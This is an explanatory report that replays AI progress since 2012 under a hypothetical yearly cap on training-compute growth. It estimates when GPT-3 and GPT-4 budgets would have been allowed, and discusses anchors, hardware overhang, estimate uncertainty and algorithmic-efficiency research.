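# AI progress since 2012 under a hypothetical cap on training-compute growth

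## What does it mean to replay AI history under a compute cap?

AI developers build a model by running an enormous amount of arithmetic over a body of data. Between 2012 and 2020, the largest training runs grew by a factor of several hundred thousand, and the models got much better. Researchers still disagree about how much of the improvement came from bigger runs and how much from better methods and data, some of which might have appeared anyway. One way to study this question is to replay the period with a cap on the growth of training runs. If a rule had let the largest run no more than double in size each year since 2012, when would something like GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in May 2020, have existed?

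Lohn and Musser (2022) estimate in *AI and Compute* that GPT-3 used 600,000 times the computing power of AlexNet, the 2012 model that set off the current era. That is a little over nineteen doublings, so under a cap of one doubling a year, a run of GPT-3's size would have had to wait until about 2031. This rough calculation probably gives too late a date for a system like GPT-3, because developers would have had eleven more years than OpenAI had in 2020 to find methods that need less computing power. It is hard to estimate how much less they would have needed in a world where nobody could do a really big run.

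### Training compute and the three models

A model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them bit by bit until the model makes good predictions about its data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, whereas FLOP/s measures a chip's speed. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that can do 312 trillion operations a second, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it runs for a week.

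Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, converted from Lohn and Musser's figure. That much computation would take about 1,700 A100s a week at peak speed, which real chips never quite reach, or an ordinary laptop several thousand years.

AlexNet, at the start of the period, was an image-recognition system. Its success drew researchers to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Before AlexNet, the computing power used to train record-setting models doubled about every two years, roughly in line with improvements in chips. Afterwards it grew roughly fourfold a year. GPT-3, a product of that growth, learned to continue a piece of text. It did this well enough to write news articles that readers took for human work and to produce passable computer code, though nobody had specifically set out to teach it to code. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and was far more capable.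 OpenAI never published its training compute, so every figure for it is an outside estimate. Both models are well behind those of 2026, but they are good markers because many people remember roughly what they could and couldn't do.

Most of GPT-3's training was pre-training, a single huge run over a mass of text. Post-training is what developers do to the model afterwards, such as fine-tuning it on selected examples or training it towards answers that people rate highly. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model. Yet they cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A cap that counts operations would therefore barely limit post-training, even though it can greatly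 improve a model. The 1% figure is also out of date for the newest models, which get much of their reasoning ability from post-training, and companies publish too little about how much compute they use for it to establish a trend.

### Scaling laws and effective compute

Why expect a smaller budget to produce a weaker model in the first place? The main evidence is a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. It concerns a model's loss, a score for how badly the model predicts. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that actually came next. In its simplest form the law is

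L = a × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. Take α = 0.05 and a model with a loss of 3.0, both purely for illustration. Ten times the compute brings the loss down to 2.67. Another factor of ten brings it to 2.38. A mere doubling, from the same starting point, gets it to 2.90. So every tenfold increase shaves off the same 11%, and every improvement of that size costs ten times as much as the one before. (Fuller versions of the formula add a constant, for the error that no amount of compute will remove.)

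Loss is very different from what most people mean by capability. Heim and Koessler claim only that the two tend to improve together. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives loss more weight in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), arguing that progress in the kind of prediction loss measures is the key to understanding how AI advances.

A fitted formula like this one holds for a single recipe. Suppose somebody now finds a better recipe, which reaches any given loss with half the compute. A developer with 10²³ FLOP to spend can then train the model that used to take 2 × 10²³, exactly as if the budget had doubled. Algorithmic efficiency is the name for how little compute a given capability needs, and here it has improved by a factor of two. Effective compute is the product:

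effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

The replay has to track effective compute, the product of training compute and efficiency. A growth cap directly limits only training compute. If training compute and efficiency both double in a year, effective compute quadruples, and the developer is as well off as an uncapped one whose training compute quadrupled with no gain in efficiency.

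The research group Epoch AI defines effective compute in the same way. It cautions that better data reduces the compute needed just as better algorithms do, so the usual phrase "algorithmic progress" covers more than algorithms. It also cautions that the definition assumes an improvement multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every size of training run, which may be badly wrong for some of the most important improvements.

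### Growth caps, fixed limits and pauses

A growth cap sets a ceiling on training compute that rises on a schedule. If the ceiling starts at C₀ and grows by a factor g each year, after t years it is C₀ × gᵗ. Doubling every year would make it 1,024 times higher after a decade, while quadrupling every year would make it about a million times higher.

A fixed limit stays at the same number of FLOP every year. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, by Andrea Miotti and a co-author, drafts one that would ban the development of AI systems above a set amount of compute. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and the US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set one at 10²⁶. Developers may still train models above these thresholds, but they take on duties such as notifying the authorities and reporting on safety tests.

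A pause stops the most capable models from improving, at least for a while. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes one version, in which companies would spend all their computing power on serving customers and none on training.

Under a growth cap, a developer can use each new method in the next permitted run, so models keep improving faster than the ceiling rises. During a pause, no training run can use the new methods, so they accumulate. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this stockpile a "software overhang", and worries that developers would apply it all at once when training resumed, or that rivals would steal it in the meantime. A growth cap also creates a stockpile, but of chips that their owners aren't allowed to combine in one big run.

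A growth cap can also cause an accidental pause if its ceiling starts below the compute used in a past training run. Nobody is then allowed to exceed that run until the ceiling catches up. A commenter pointed this out about *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, which proposes growth of 58% a year.

All this became a live political question in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Most of the proposals since then would limit something other than the growth of training compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that goes into making models more capable, and Pachocki's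 essay proposes limiting the loss that a new model may reach. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would limit how soon a new model may help to build its successors, with a wait of 60 to 90 days according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

### What a replay can test

Estimates of the compute used to train individual models cover at least a decade. This makes retrodiction possible for a compute cap, which means applying the rule to a past whose outcome is already known. By contrast, nobody can look up what a 60-day wait would have done in 2019.

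Replaying history has the advantage that the outcome is known. At the start of 2022, Lohn and Musser had to guess how long the growth in compute could last. They calculated that if the trend they were following continued at constant prices, a training run would cost more than the annual output of the US economy by mid-2026, and concluded that the trend would have to break within two or three years. A retrodiction can instead use the dates of the large training runs and their recorded or estimated sizes. These are enough to calculate when a given cap would first have constrained a run, and how far the dates shift if the cap's growth rate or starting point changes. The exercise also exposes rules with absurd consequences, such as a cap that an existing model already exceeds.

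No record exists of a decade of AI progress under a compute cap. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had done a training run of GPT-4's size in 2018. A good answer would separate the contribution of compute from that of five years of new methods, but nobody did that run. The reverse experiment, training with recent methods on an old compute budget, is much easier because the runs are small. However, those methods came from laboratories whose computing power kept growing, so a model trained with them in 2026 can't show whether laboratories with less compute would have found them.

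Using the result to predict the effect of a cap in the 2030s, or even next year, is riskier still. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the losses OpenAI published for 13 of its models on the same held-out sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also sees a sharp speed-up across the industry since roughly the summer, and attributes it mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. People did nearly all of that work in the years from AlexNet to GPT-4. If Amodei is right, how long a cap would have delayed GPT-4 is weak evidence of how long the same cap would delay progress now.

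### What any answer has to specify

Every date a replay produces depends on the chosen cap and target, and on an assumption about how algorithms and data change in the meantime.

The cap's anchor, meaning the date and size of the training run from which the ceiling starts to rise, can matter as much as its growth rate. If the ceiling doubles every year, an anchor ten times larger brings every later date forward by 3.3 years. The effect of the cap also depends on what it counts. Adding a further 14% for post-training compute, the top of Heim and Koessler's range, would delay a run by only about ten weeks, but the benefit of post-training is equivalent to five to twenty times the compute, or 2.3 to 4.3 years of doublings. A limit on the operations in a single run would still let a company own any number of chips and use them for thousands of small experiments, while a limit on chips would restrict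 both.

The target also needs a precise definition, because "something like GPT-3" can mean two things. It can mean a training run as large as GPT-3's, in which case the answer is a budget date, the date when the ceiling reaches 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. It can also mean a model that does what GPT-3 did, however it was trained. The two meanings can give very different dates. Epoch AI points to gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model that used about the same training compute as GPT-3 and does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. Presumably, a smaller run with gpt-oss-20b's methods would have been enough to match GPT-3.

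That leaves algorithms and data, which account for most of the disagreement. Under a cap that lets training compute double each year, a target that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute would take about ten years to reach if methods didn't improve. It would take about five if the efficiency of methods also doubled every year, regardless of the cap.

Restricting compute may also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers have to run experiments to develop new algorithms and check that they work (Barnett, 2025). The compute-tied share, s, is the fraction of algorithmic progress that would have slowed in step with compute. Its true value could easily lie between 0 and 1. If the cap halves the pace of compute growth, from two doublings a year to one, then with s = 0 algorithms improve as before and the wait is still five years. With s = 1, the pace of algorithmic progress halves as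 well, and the wait is a little over six and a half years.

Data is hard to account for in s. Other, often larger, models generated some of the training data that lets newer models do so much with so little compute, and under a cap some of those larger models would not have existed.

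## When would a cap have allowed the computing budgets of GPT-3 and GPT-4?

The date when a cap would allow a given training run depends only on the run's compute and the cap's starting point and growth rate, so calculating it requires no assumptions about algorithms or data. If the cap had started at AlexNet's training compute at the end of September 2012 and doubled every year, it would reach the compute used for GPT-3 in January 2032 and for GPT-4 in February 2038. In December 2026 the cap would be about 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly one thirty-sixth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 more than six years earlier.

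These dates are less exact than they look. They depend on estimates of the compute used to train particular models, and outsiders made some of those estimates with little information. They also depend on the choice of anchor, which can move the dates by a decade.

### How fast the largest runs grew

In *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), OpenAI found that the training compute used for well-known results had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. By OpenAI's estimate, AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind published in October 2017, used 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet. Lohn and Musser were still extrapolating this trend in early 2022, though it no longer held. If it had continued until now, the largest runs would use around 5 × 10³² FLOP, about half a million times as much as any publicly known run.

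OpenAI's trend was based on 15 systems. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 and found slower growth, with compute doubling about every six months since 2010. The paper also separated out a group of unusually large models, mostly from big companies, that began to appear in late 2015. These used about a hundred times as much compute as the rest, but their compute doubled more slowly, about every ten months. Sevilla and colleagues chose the members of this group by intuition, justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold, and weren't confident in the distinction.

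Much of the disagreement about the late 2010s is over AlphaGo Zero's training compute. OpenAI's ratio implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, close to half of GPT-3's total. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis in which Alex Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero and concluded that growth had stalled. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/200 of OpenAI's figure. By that estimate, GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Epoch's figure seems to leave out the compute used to generate the self-play games that AlphaGo Zero learned from. Generating those games took far more compute than adjusting the network.

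Even with the lower figure, the training-compute record grew slowly for almost three years. In Epoch AI's current table, the neural network behind Google's translation service held the record in September 2016, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and by the summer of 2019 the record was only about a third higher. Nvidia's Megatron-BERT more than doubled it that September. Eight months later, GPT-3 used about fourteen times as much compute as Megatron-BERT.

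In 2024 Epoch AI refitted the trend with three times as many models. Between 2010 and May 2024, training compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year among notable models and 5.3 a year among models in the top ten by compute at release. For the top-ten group, a trend that slows to a factor of 4.2 a year around 2018 fits better. The slowdown could have begun anywhere from late 2016 to the summer of 2019, and the later growth rate drops to 3.3 if the analysis includes AlphaGo Zero and a related program.

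Training compute for language models grew faster than the overall frontier at first, which matters for any cap aimed at GPT-3. It grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from June 2017, because language models started far behind. OpenAI's first GPT, released in June 2018, used 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, when image and translation systems were already using several hundred times as much. Two years later, GPT-3 used 17,000 times as much as GPT-1. Most of that increase was catching up with other branches of AI. The largest language models reached the overall frontier around mid-2020, and their training compute has since grown at about the same pace as the frontier.

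That pace has held. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run Epoch AI names is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A newer model has probably overtaken it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures from October that put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. Compute hasn't risen with every release, though. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

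### What a single estimate is worth

The estimate for AlexNet is unusually reliable because OpenAI calculated it in two ways and got similar results. According to the AlexNet paper, training took between five and six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. If the cards ran at a third of their peak speed, that comes to 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Multiplying the operations needed for one image by 1.2 million images and 90 passes through them gives about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is the figure Epoch AI uses. OpenAI still aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

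Other estimates differ by more. For Seq2Seq, an influential 2014 translation network, OpenAI calculated between 7 and 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Epoch AI's estimate is 5.6 × 10¹⁹, about seven times as much. OpenAI's estimate for Google's 2016 translation system includes a factor of about 32, a compromise between two guesses about how the production version differed from the published one. Epoch AI's estimate for that system is almost the same as OpenAI's. The record the system held for about nineteen months therefore depends partly on that factor.

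*Estimation*, the guide to Epoch AI's database, grades each estimate by its precision. With 90% confidence, an estimate marked "Confident" should lie within a factor of 3 of the truth, one marked "Likely" within a factor of 10, and one marked "Speculative" within a factor of 31. The guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" estimate, because Epoch AI had to infer the length of the run and the hardware from second-hand reports.

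If the cap doubles every year, an error of a factor of 3 in a compute estimate moves a budget date by 1.6 years, a factor of 10 by 3.3 years, and a factor of 31 by almost 5. GPT-4's budget date, estimated as February 2038, could therefore fall anywhere from early 2033 to early 2043. GPT-3's date is much more certain, because OpenAI published the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. An error in AlexNet's figure would shift both dates together by a year or a year and a half.

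### Landmark systems under a yearly doubling

The calculation itself is short:

budget date = start + log₂(target FLOP ÷ anchor FLOP) ÷ doublings per year

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two runs. GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 660,000 times AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷, which is 19.3 doublings. GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 25.4 doublings above AlexNet. A cap of one doubling a year would therefore have allowed GPT-3's budget 19.3 years after AlexNet and GPT-4's 25.4 years after. GPT-4 actually took ten and a half years from AlexNet, an average of 2.4 doublings a year, so the cap would have made the wait about 2.4 times as long.

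Repeating the calculation for other well-known systems shows when the cap would have started to limit training compute. Nearly all later language models share the network design of the original Transformer, which a team at Google developed. BERT, Google's 2018 language model, learned by filling in missing words. GPT-2 was OpenAI's successor to the first GPT. All the sizes come from Epoch AI.

| System | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Ceiling at that date (FLOP) | Run ÷ ceiling | Budget date |
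|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.6 | September 2016 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 42 | March 2023 |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.8 | January 2018 |
| BERT-Large | October 2018 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | 9 | December 2021 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ | 49 | September 2024 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 9.5 × 10¹⁹ | 3,300 | January 2032 |
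| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 32,000 | February 2038 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 150,000 | September 2042 |

The cap would have allowed both the Transformer and GPT-1, so it would not have directly forbidden the Transformer architecture on which GPT-3 and GPT-4 depend. Both were close to the limit, and an error of a factor of two would put either of them over it, but the delay would then have been only months. OpenAI's 2018 analysis lists other important results that used modest amounts of compute, including the Adam optimiser, which became a standard method for adjusting a network's parameters, and the 2014 translation model that introduced attention, the Transformer's central mechanism. The cap would have allowed these too, though the translation model only just.

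Some models on the way to GPT-3 and GPT-4 would have broken the cap. The first was a language model that Google published in January 2013, less than four months after AlexNet, which used more than four times the permitted compute. Seq2Seq, in 2014, used about 4 or about 30 times the permitted compute, depending on the estimate. ResNet-152, the image-recognition network with which Microsoft showed in 2015 that very deep networks could work, used a little over twice the permitted compute and would have been delayed by about fourteen months.

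AlphaGo Zero's place in the table depends on whether the games it played against itself count towards the limit. If they do, as in OpenAI's figure, its budget date moves from March 2023 to December 2030. Anybody drafting a cap would have to decide whether computation that produces training data is part of training. This question hardly arises for GPT-3, which learned from text that people had written.

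In 2026 the cap would allow a training run of 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. An image-recognition network called ResNeXt-101 used that much in May 2018, and RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, used about the same in July 2019. The cap would have first allowed GPT-2's training compute a little over two years ago, and that of Google's 2016 translation system this July.

### A faster, slower or later cap

Tripling every year is 1.58 doublings a year, and growing 58% a year is about two thirds of a doubling a year. The table shows the years in which the cap would reach GPT-3's and GPT-4's training compute, in that order, for three growth rates and four anchors.

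| Anchor | 58% a year | Doubling | Tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line: 1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, September 2012 | 2045 / 2054 | 2034 / 2040 | 2026 / 2030 |
| AlexNet: 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, September 2012 | 2041 / 2050 | 2032 / 2038 | 2024 / 2028 |
| ResNeXt-101: 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, May 2018 | 2026 / 2035 | 2023 / 2029 | 2021 / 2025 |
| GPT-3: 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, May 2020 | – / 2029 | – / 2026 | – / 2024 |

The permitted growth rate matters more the earlier the cap starts. With a cap starting from AlexNet, GPT-4's budget would be allowed 22 years later under 58% annual growth than under annual tripling. With a cap starting from GPT-3, the gap is about five years. Annual tripling from May 2020 would have delayed GPT-4's budget by only one year, to March 2024, because compute actually grew by a factor of about 4.5 a year between the two models. Annual doubling from GPT-3 would delay it to June 2026.

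Starting the cap later would have allowed these budgets much sooner. The largest training run grew by 14 doublings in the five and a half years between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101. A cap of one doubling a year would have stretched that growth over 14 years, so starting the cap at ResNeXt-101 instead of AlexNet brings every later date forward by more than eight years, or about a year and a half for each year of delay.

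An earlier start makes the cap tighter only while the largest training runs are growing faster than the cap. When they grow more slowly, an earlier start makes it looser, because the limit keeps rising while nobody uses the extra room. AlexNet was not the largest training run of its day. Epoch AI lists two Google language models from June 2007, which counted short sequences of words and ran on as many as 1,500 processors. The larger used 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A doubling cap anchored on it would have reached GPT-3's budget in March 2025, seven years sooner than one anchored on AlexNet. Similarly, a doubling cap anchored on Google's translation system of September 2016 would not have stopped any run in Epoch AI's table until October 2019, when DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, used twice the permitted compute.

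For a cap on the largest permitted run, the largest existing run seems a more natural starting point than the trend line through all models, though a single record-setting run is a poor anchor if it is an outlier. The trend line describes the typical notable model, so using it as the ceiling would have banned AlexNet itself and many other systems of the time. Sevilla and colleagues' line starts at about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2012, roughly a fifth of AlexNet's figure, which makes every date a little over two years later under a yearly doubling. Applying the 2007 figure from September 2012 onwards gives mid-2030 for GPT-3 and mid-2036 for GPT-4, a year and a half earlier than the dates based on AlexNet.

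In 2018, a separate cap for language models would have been far stricter than one for all of AI. Anchored on GPT-1 in June 2018 and doubling yearly, it would have reached GPT-3's budget in June 2032. The cap anchored on AlexNet gives almost the same date, since GPT-1 was close to that ceiling when it appeared. A cap on all of AI, imposed in spring 2018 and anchored on ResNeXt-101, would have let language models catch up with the frontier unhindered and reach GPT-3's budget in June 2023. The nine-year difference depends entirely on whether the rule lets one field use the higher limit set by another field's models.

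### The 2023 proposal for growth of 58% a year

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, an online post from the spring of 2023, works through a schedule of this kind. Its author modeled the target on the Paris climate agreement's 2°C goal and wanted a number that people could support even if they disagreed about why it was needed or how to enforce it. Jaime Sevilla had suggested 0.2 orders of magnitude (58%) a year, about the rate at which training runs grew before deep learning. From 10²⁴ FLOP in January 2022, the limit rises to 6.3 × 10²⁴ in 2026, 10²⁵ in 2027 and 4 × 10²⁹ in 2050.

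GPT-4 came out shortly before the post. Its training compute, estimated at 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was far over the limit. By the author's arithmetic, OpenAI would have had to wait until 29 March 2029. Epoch AI's current, lower estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP moves the date to August 2028, more than seven months earlier.

The author defended the wait on economic grounds, arguing that society needs five to ten years to absorb a technology like GPT-4 and would gain little from anything stronger in the meantime. Some commenters disliked the anchor, and one argued that a ceiling below an existing model would never win acceptance, since every company without a GPT-4 of its own would be agreeing to second-class status until 2029. The author replied that if the limit started from the frontier on the day of signing, anyone who wanted a looser limit would have a reason to stall the talks. Any anchor set in the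 future has this problem, because with training compute growing fivefold a year, a six-month delay more than doubles the starting point.

The post's rule also differs from a plain growth cap in how it counts compute. If a model is built on another, the rule adds the other's compute, and for a system of several models it uses their total. More importantly, if a major new algorithm divides the compute needed for a given test score by some factor, the rule multiplies the counted compute of every model that uses the algorithm by the same factor. The rule therefore limits effective compute, and it would not allow a model as capable as GPT-4 until March 2029, however its developers built it.

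Epoch AI has estimated that algorithmic progress makes training about three times as efficient each year, with a range from two to six. If methods improve threefold a year and the counted total may rise by only 58%, the rule, taken literally, would cut the number of operations a developer may actually perform by nearly half every year. A limit of 10²⁴ operations in January 2022 would fall to about 4 × 10²² by January 2027, well below what GPT-3 used. The author may not have intended this. The wording covers only "major" innovations, and the post leaves the exact measure open to revision. Somebody would also have to set a factor for each innovation, and the answer can depend on the test chosen.

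### Hardware running ahead of the ceiling

The longest discussion under the post was about the objection that unused hardware would pile up. If available computing power grows faster than the cap, the largest permitted run uses a shrinking share of it, and anyone willing to break the rule can get far ahead of those who follow it. The commenter who raised this wanted the cap to grow slightly faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Another commenter pointed out that a cap growing 58% a year already does, and the first conceded.

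The reply works for a developer with a fixed budget. On its trends page, Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023; its earlier estimate was 35%. A developer who spent the same sum every year would slowly fall behind a ceiling that rose by 58% a year, and quickly behind one that doubled every year. But AI companies have spent more every year. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, faster than either ceiling. It's hard to guess how much of this buying would continue under a cap. Companies would still want chips for serving customers and running small experiments, though customers might pay less for weaker models.

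The AlexNet-anchored ceiling is very low by today's standards. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could complete more than 20 such runs each month. At 20 a month, it would use the permitted 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP in about a minute. Far less equipment could break the cap. About 140 A100 chips, running for a week at a third of their peak speed, would reach the ceiling, and 5,000 would match GPT-3's training compute, which is 36 times the ceiling. One commenter thought that policing people who broke the cap might still be easier than making very powerful AI safe in a hurry.

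Hardware was also far ahead of training runs without a cap. From 2004 to 2008 the world's fastest computer was BlueGene/L, a $290 million machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The blogger dynomight calculated that the November 2005 version could have trained GPT-2 in 41 days, assuming that GPT-2 took 10²¹ FLOP to train. Epoch AI's larger estimate of GPT-2's training compute raises this to 79 days at peak speed, or five to nine months at the 30 to 50% of peak that large training runs typically achieve. That is still feasible, though a reader of the post doubted whether enough suitable text existed in 2005. The AlexNet-anchored cap would first have allowed a run of that size in September 2024, about nineteen years after BlueGene/L could have done it.

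Epoch AI researchers simulated a training run of GPT-4's size on the GTX 580, the card that trained AlexNet, and found it possible at about ten times the cost of modern hardware, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs*. The simulation gives little indication of whether anyone could have bought enough cards. At a third of peak speed, finishing in three months would have taken around five million.

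According to dynomight, nobody tried because people in 2005 did not know how to make language models better, what it would cost or how good the result might be. Cheaper computing let them run experiments, and promising results attracted more people and money, which led to further experiments. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis suggests a related reason why training compute grew rapidly between 2010 and 2018. Experiments had been small compared with the computing power available, and developers were using up the slack. Past about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, and growth slowed. Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation, but it fits the slowdown in the record.

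Technical limits also kept researchers from using some of the spare hardware, however much they were willing to pay. According to OpenAI's analysis, few researchers had the software to train one model on many chips until about 2014, and most used between one and eight. For the next two years they could use up to a hundred, but adding more brought little benefit. New techniques made much larger numbers worthwhile only from 2016 onward.

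This weakens the objection for a cap that began in 2012 and strengthens it for one that began in 2023. Under the earlier cap, nobody would have seen GPT-3 work, and few would have had reason to learn how to run thousands of chips as one machine. A rule-breaker with that many chips would have had to bet on an unproven idea and solve the engineering alone. As dynomight argues, a demonstration that something is possible does more to set off a race than the technical details do. After GPT-4, the demonstration was public, and several companies knew how to repeat it.

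## How much of the progress came from algorithms rather than compute?

GPT-3's budget date of January 2032, under the doubling cap anchored on AlexNet, assumes that developers keep using 2020 methods. Better methods would allow a GPT-3-level model sooner, and how much sooner depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Researchers have estimated this rate in several ways, and most of their central estimates lie between a 1.7-fold and a tenfold reduction a year. Over ten years, those rates compound to reductions of about 200-fold and ten-billion-fold.

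### Swapping old and new

Hardware and software usually improve together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. One way to separate them is to run old and new software on both old and new hardware. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. They tested SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether some way of setting the variables in a long logical formula to true or false makes the whole formula true. They ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 one, giving each solver 15 minutes per problem on the same 200 problems.

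| Problems solved, out of 200 | Old solvers | New solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 37 to 73 (average 53) | 77 to 106 (average 94) |
| 2019 computer | 71 to 93 (average 80) | 188 to 195 (average 191) |

New software on the old computer did slightly better than old software on the new one, but the margin is too small to mean much. The oldest solver solved only three more problems on the new computer while another solved 56 more, so choosing different solvers could have reversed the result, and Fichte and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to other solvers or problems. A more reliable finding is that software and hardware improvements made each other more effective. On average, new software alone solved 41 more problems and new hardware alone allowed 27 more, but the two together allowed 138 more, about twice the sum of the separate gains.

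Results in other fields are similar, though they vary a good deal. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) reviews several of these fields. In linear programming, a mathematical method for planning and scheduling, computers became about 20 times faster over two decades, while better algorithms sped up the basic problems by a factor of 9 and a harder kind by about 50. In computer chess, hardware mattered roughly twice as much as software.

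### AlexNet's accuracy for 44 times less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, ran half of this swap on neural networks. They retrained image-recognition models from the years after AlexNet and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs, with half as many operations per pass. Over those seven years, the compute needed halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold saving a year.

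The figure of 44 is somewhat uncertain. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy by the 62nd of its 90 training passes, and counting only those 62 would reduce the saving to a factor of 30. Changing how the training step size shrank over time often raised the newer models' measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Progress may also have been faster in other areas. In translation, the Transformer matched the 2014 network Seq2Seq three years later with 61 times less compute.

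Hernandez and Brown thought that 44 was probably too low as a measure of all algorithmic progress, because it starts from AlexNet and so excludes the advances that made AlexNet possible. They guessed that scaling up DQN, a game-playing program from 2013, until it matched AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo did. This matters less for estimating when GPT-3 would have arrived under the cap. If the cap doesn't affect algorithmic progress, researchers in 2020 would know everything that OpenAI knew, and would be waiting for the compute needed to train GPT-3 to fall after that.

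The choice of target is a bigger difficulty. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how quickly the compute needed for different levels of ImageNet accuracy had fallen. At 60% accuracy it halved every 7.7 months, and at 88% it halved every three weeks. Taken literally, the second figure means a saving of roughly 250,000-fold a year. It is so large because old methods might never reach 88% with any amount of compute, so almost any newer method looks like an enormous saving.

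### The estimate for language models

Fitting one formula to many models avoids having to pick a single target. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, about 231 of which had enough information to use. Each had a perplexity score on one of three standard bodies of text, two of them taken from Wikipedia. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words.

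The starting point is a scaling law that splits training compute into its two ingredients, the number of parameters N and the amount of training text D:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. (Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.) The team then let both ingredients grow in value with the calendar:

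effective N = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

effective D = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. If two models have the same size and the same amount of data but the later one has a lower loss, a and b account for the difference in the fit. Better algorithms alone double effective compute every ln 2 ÷ (a + b) years. The team tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit.

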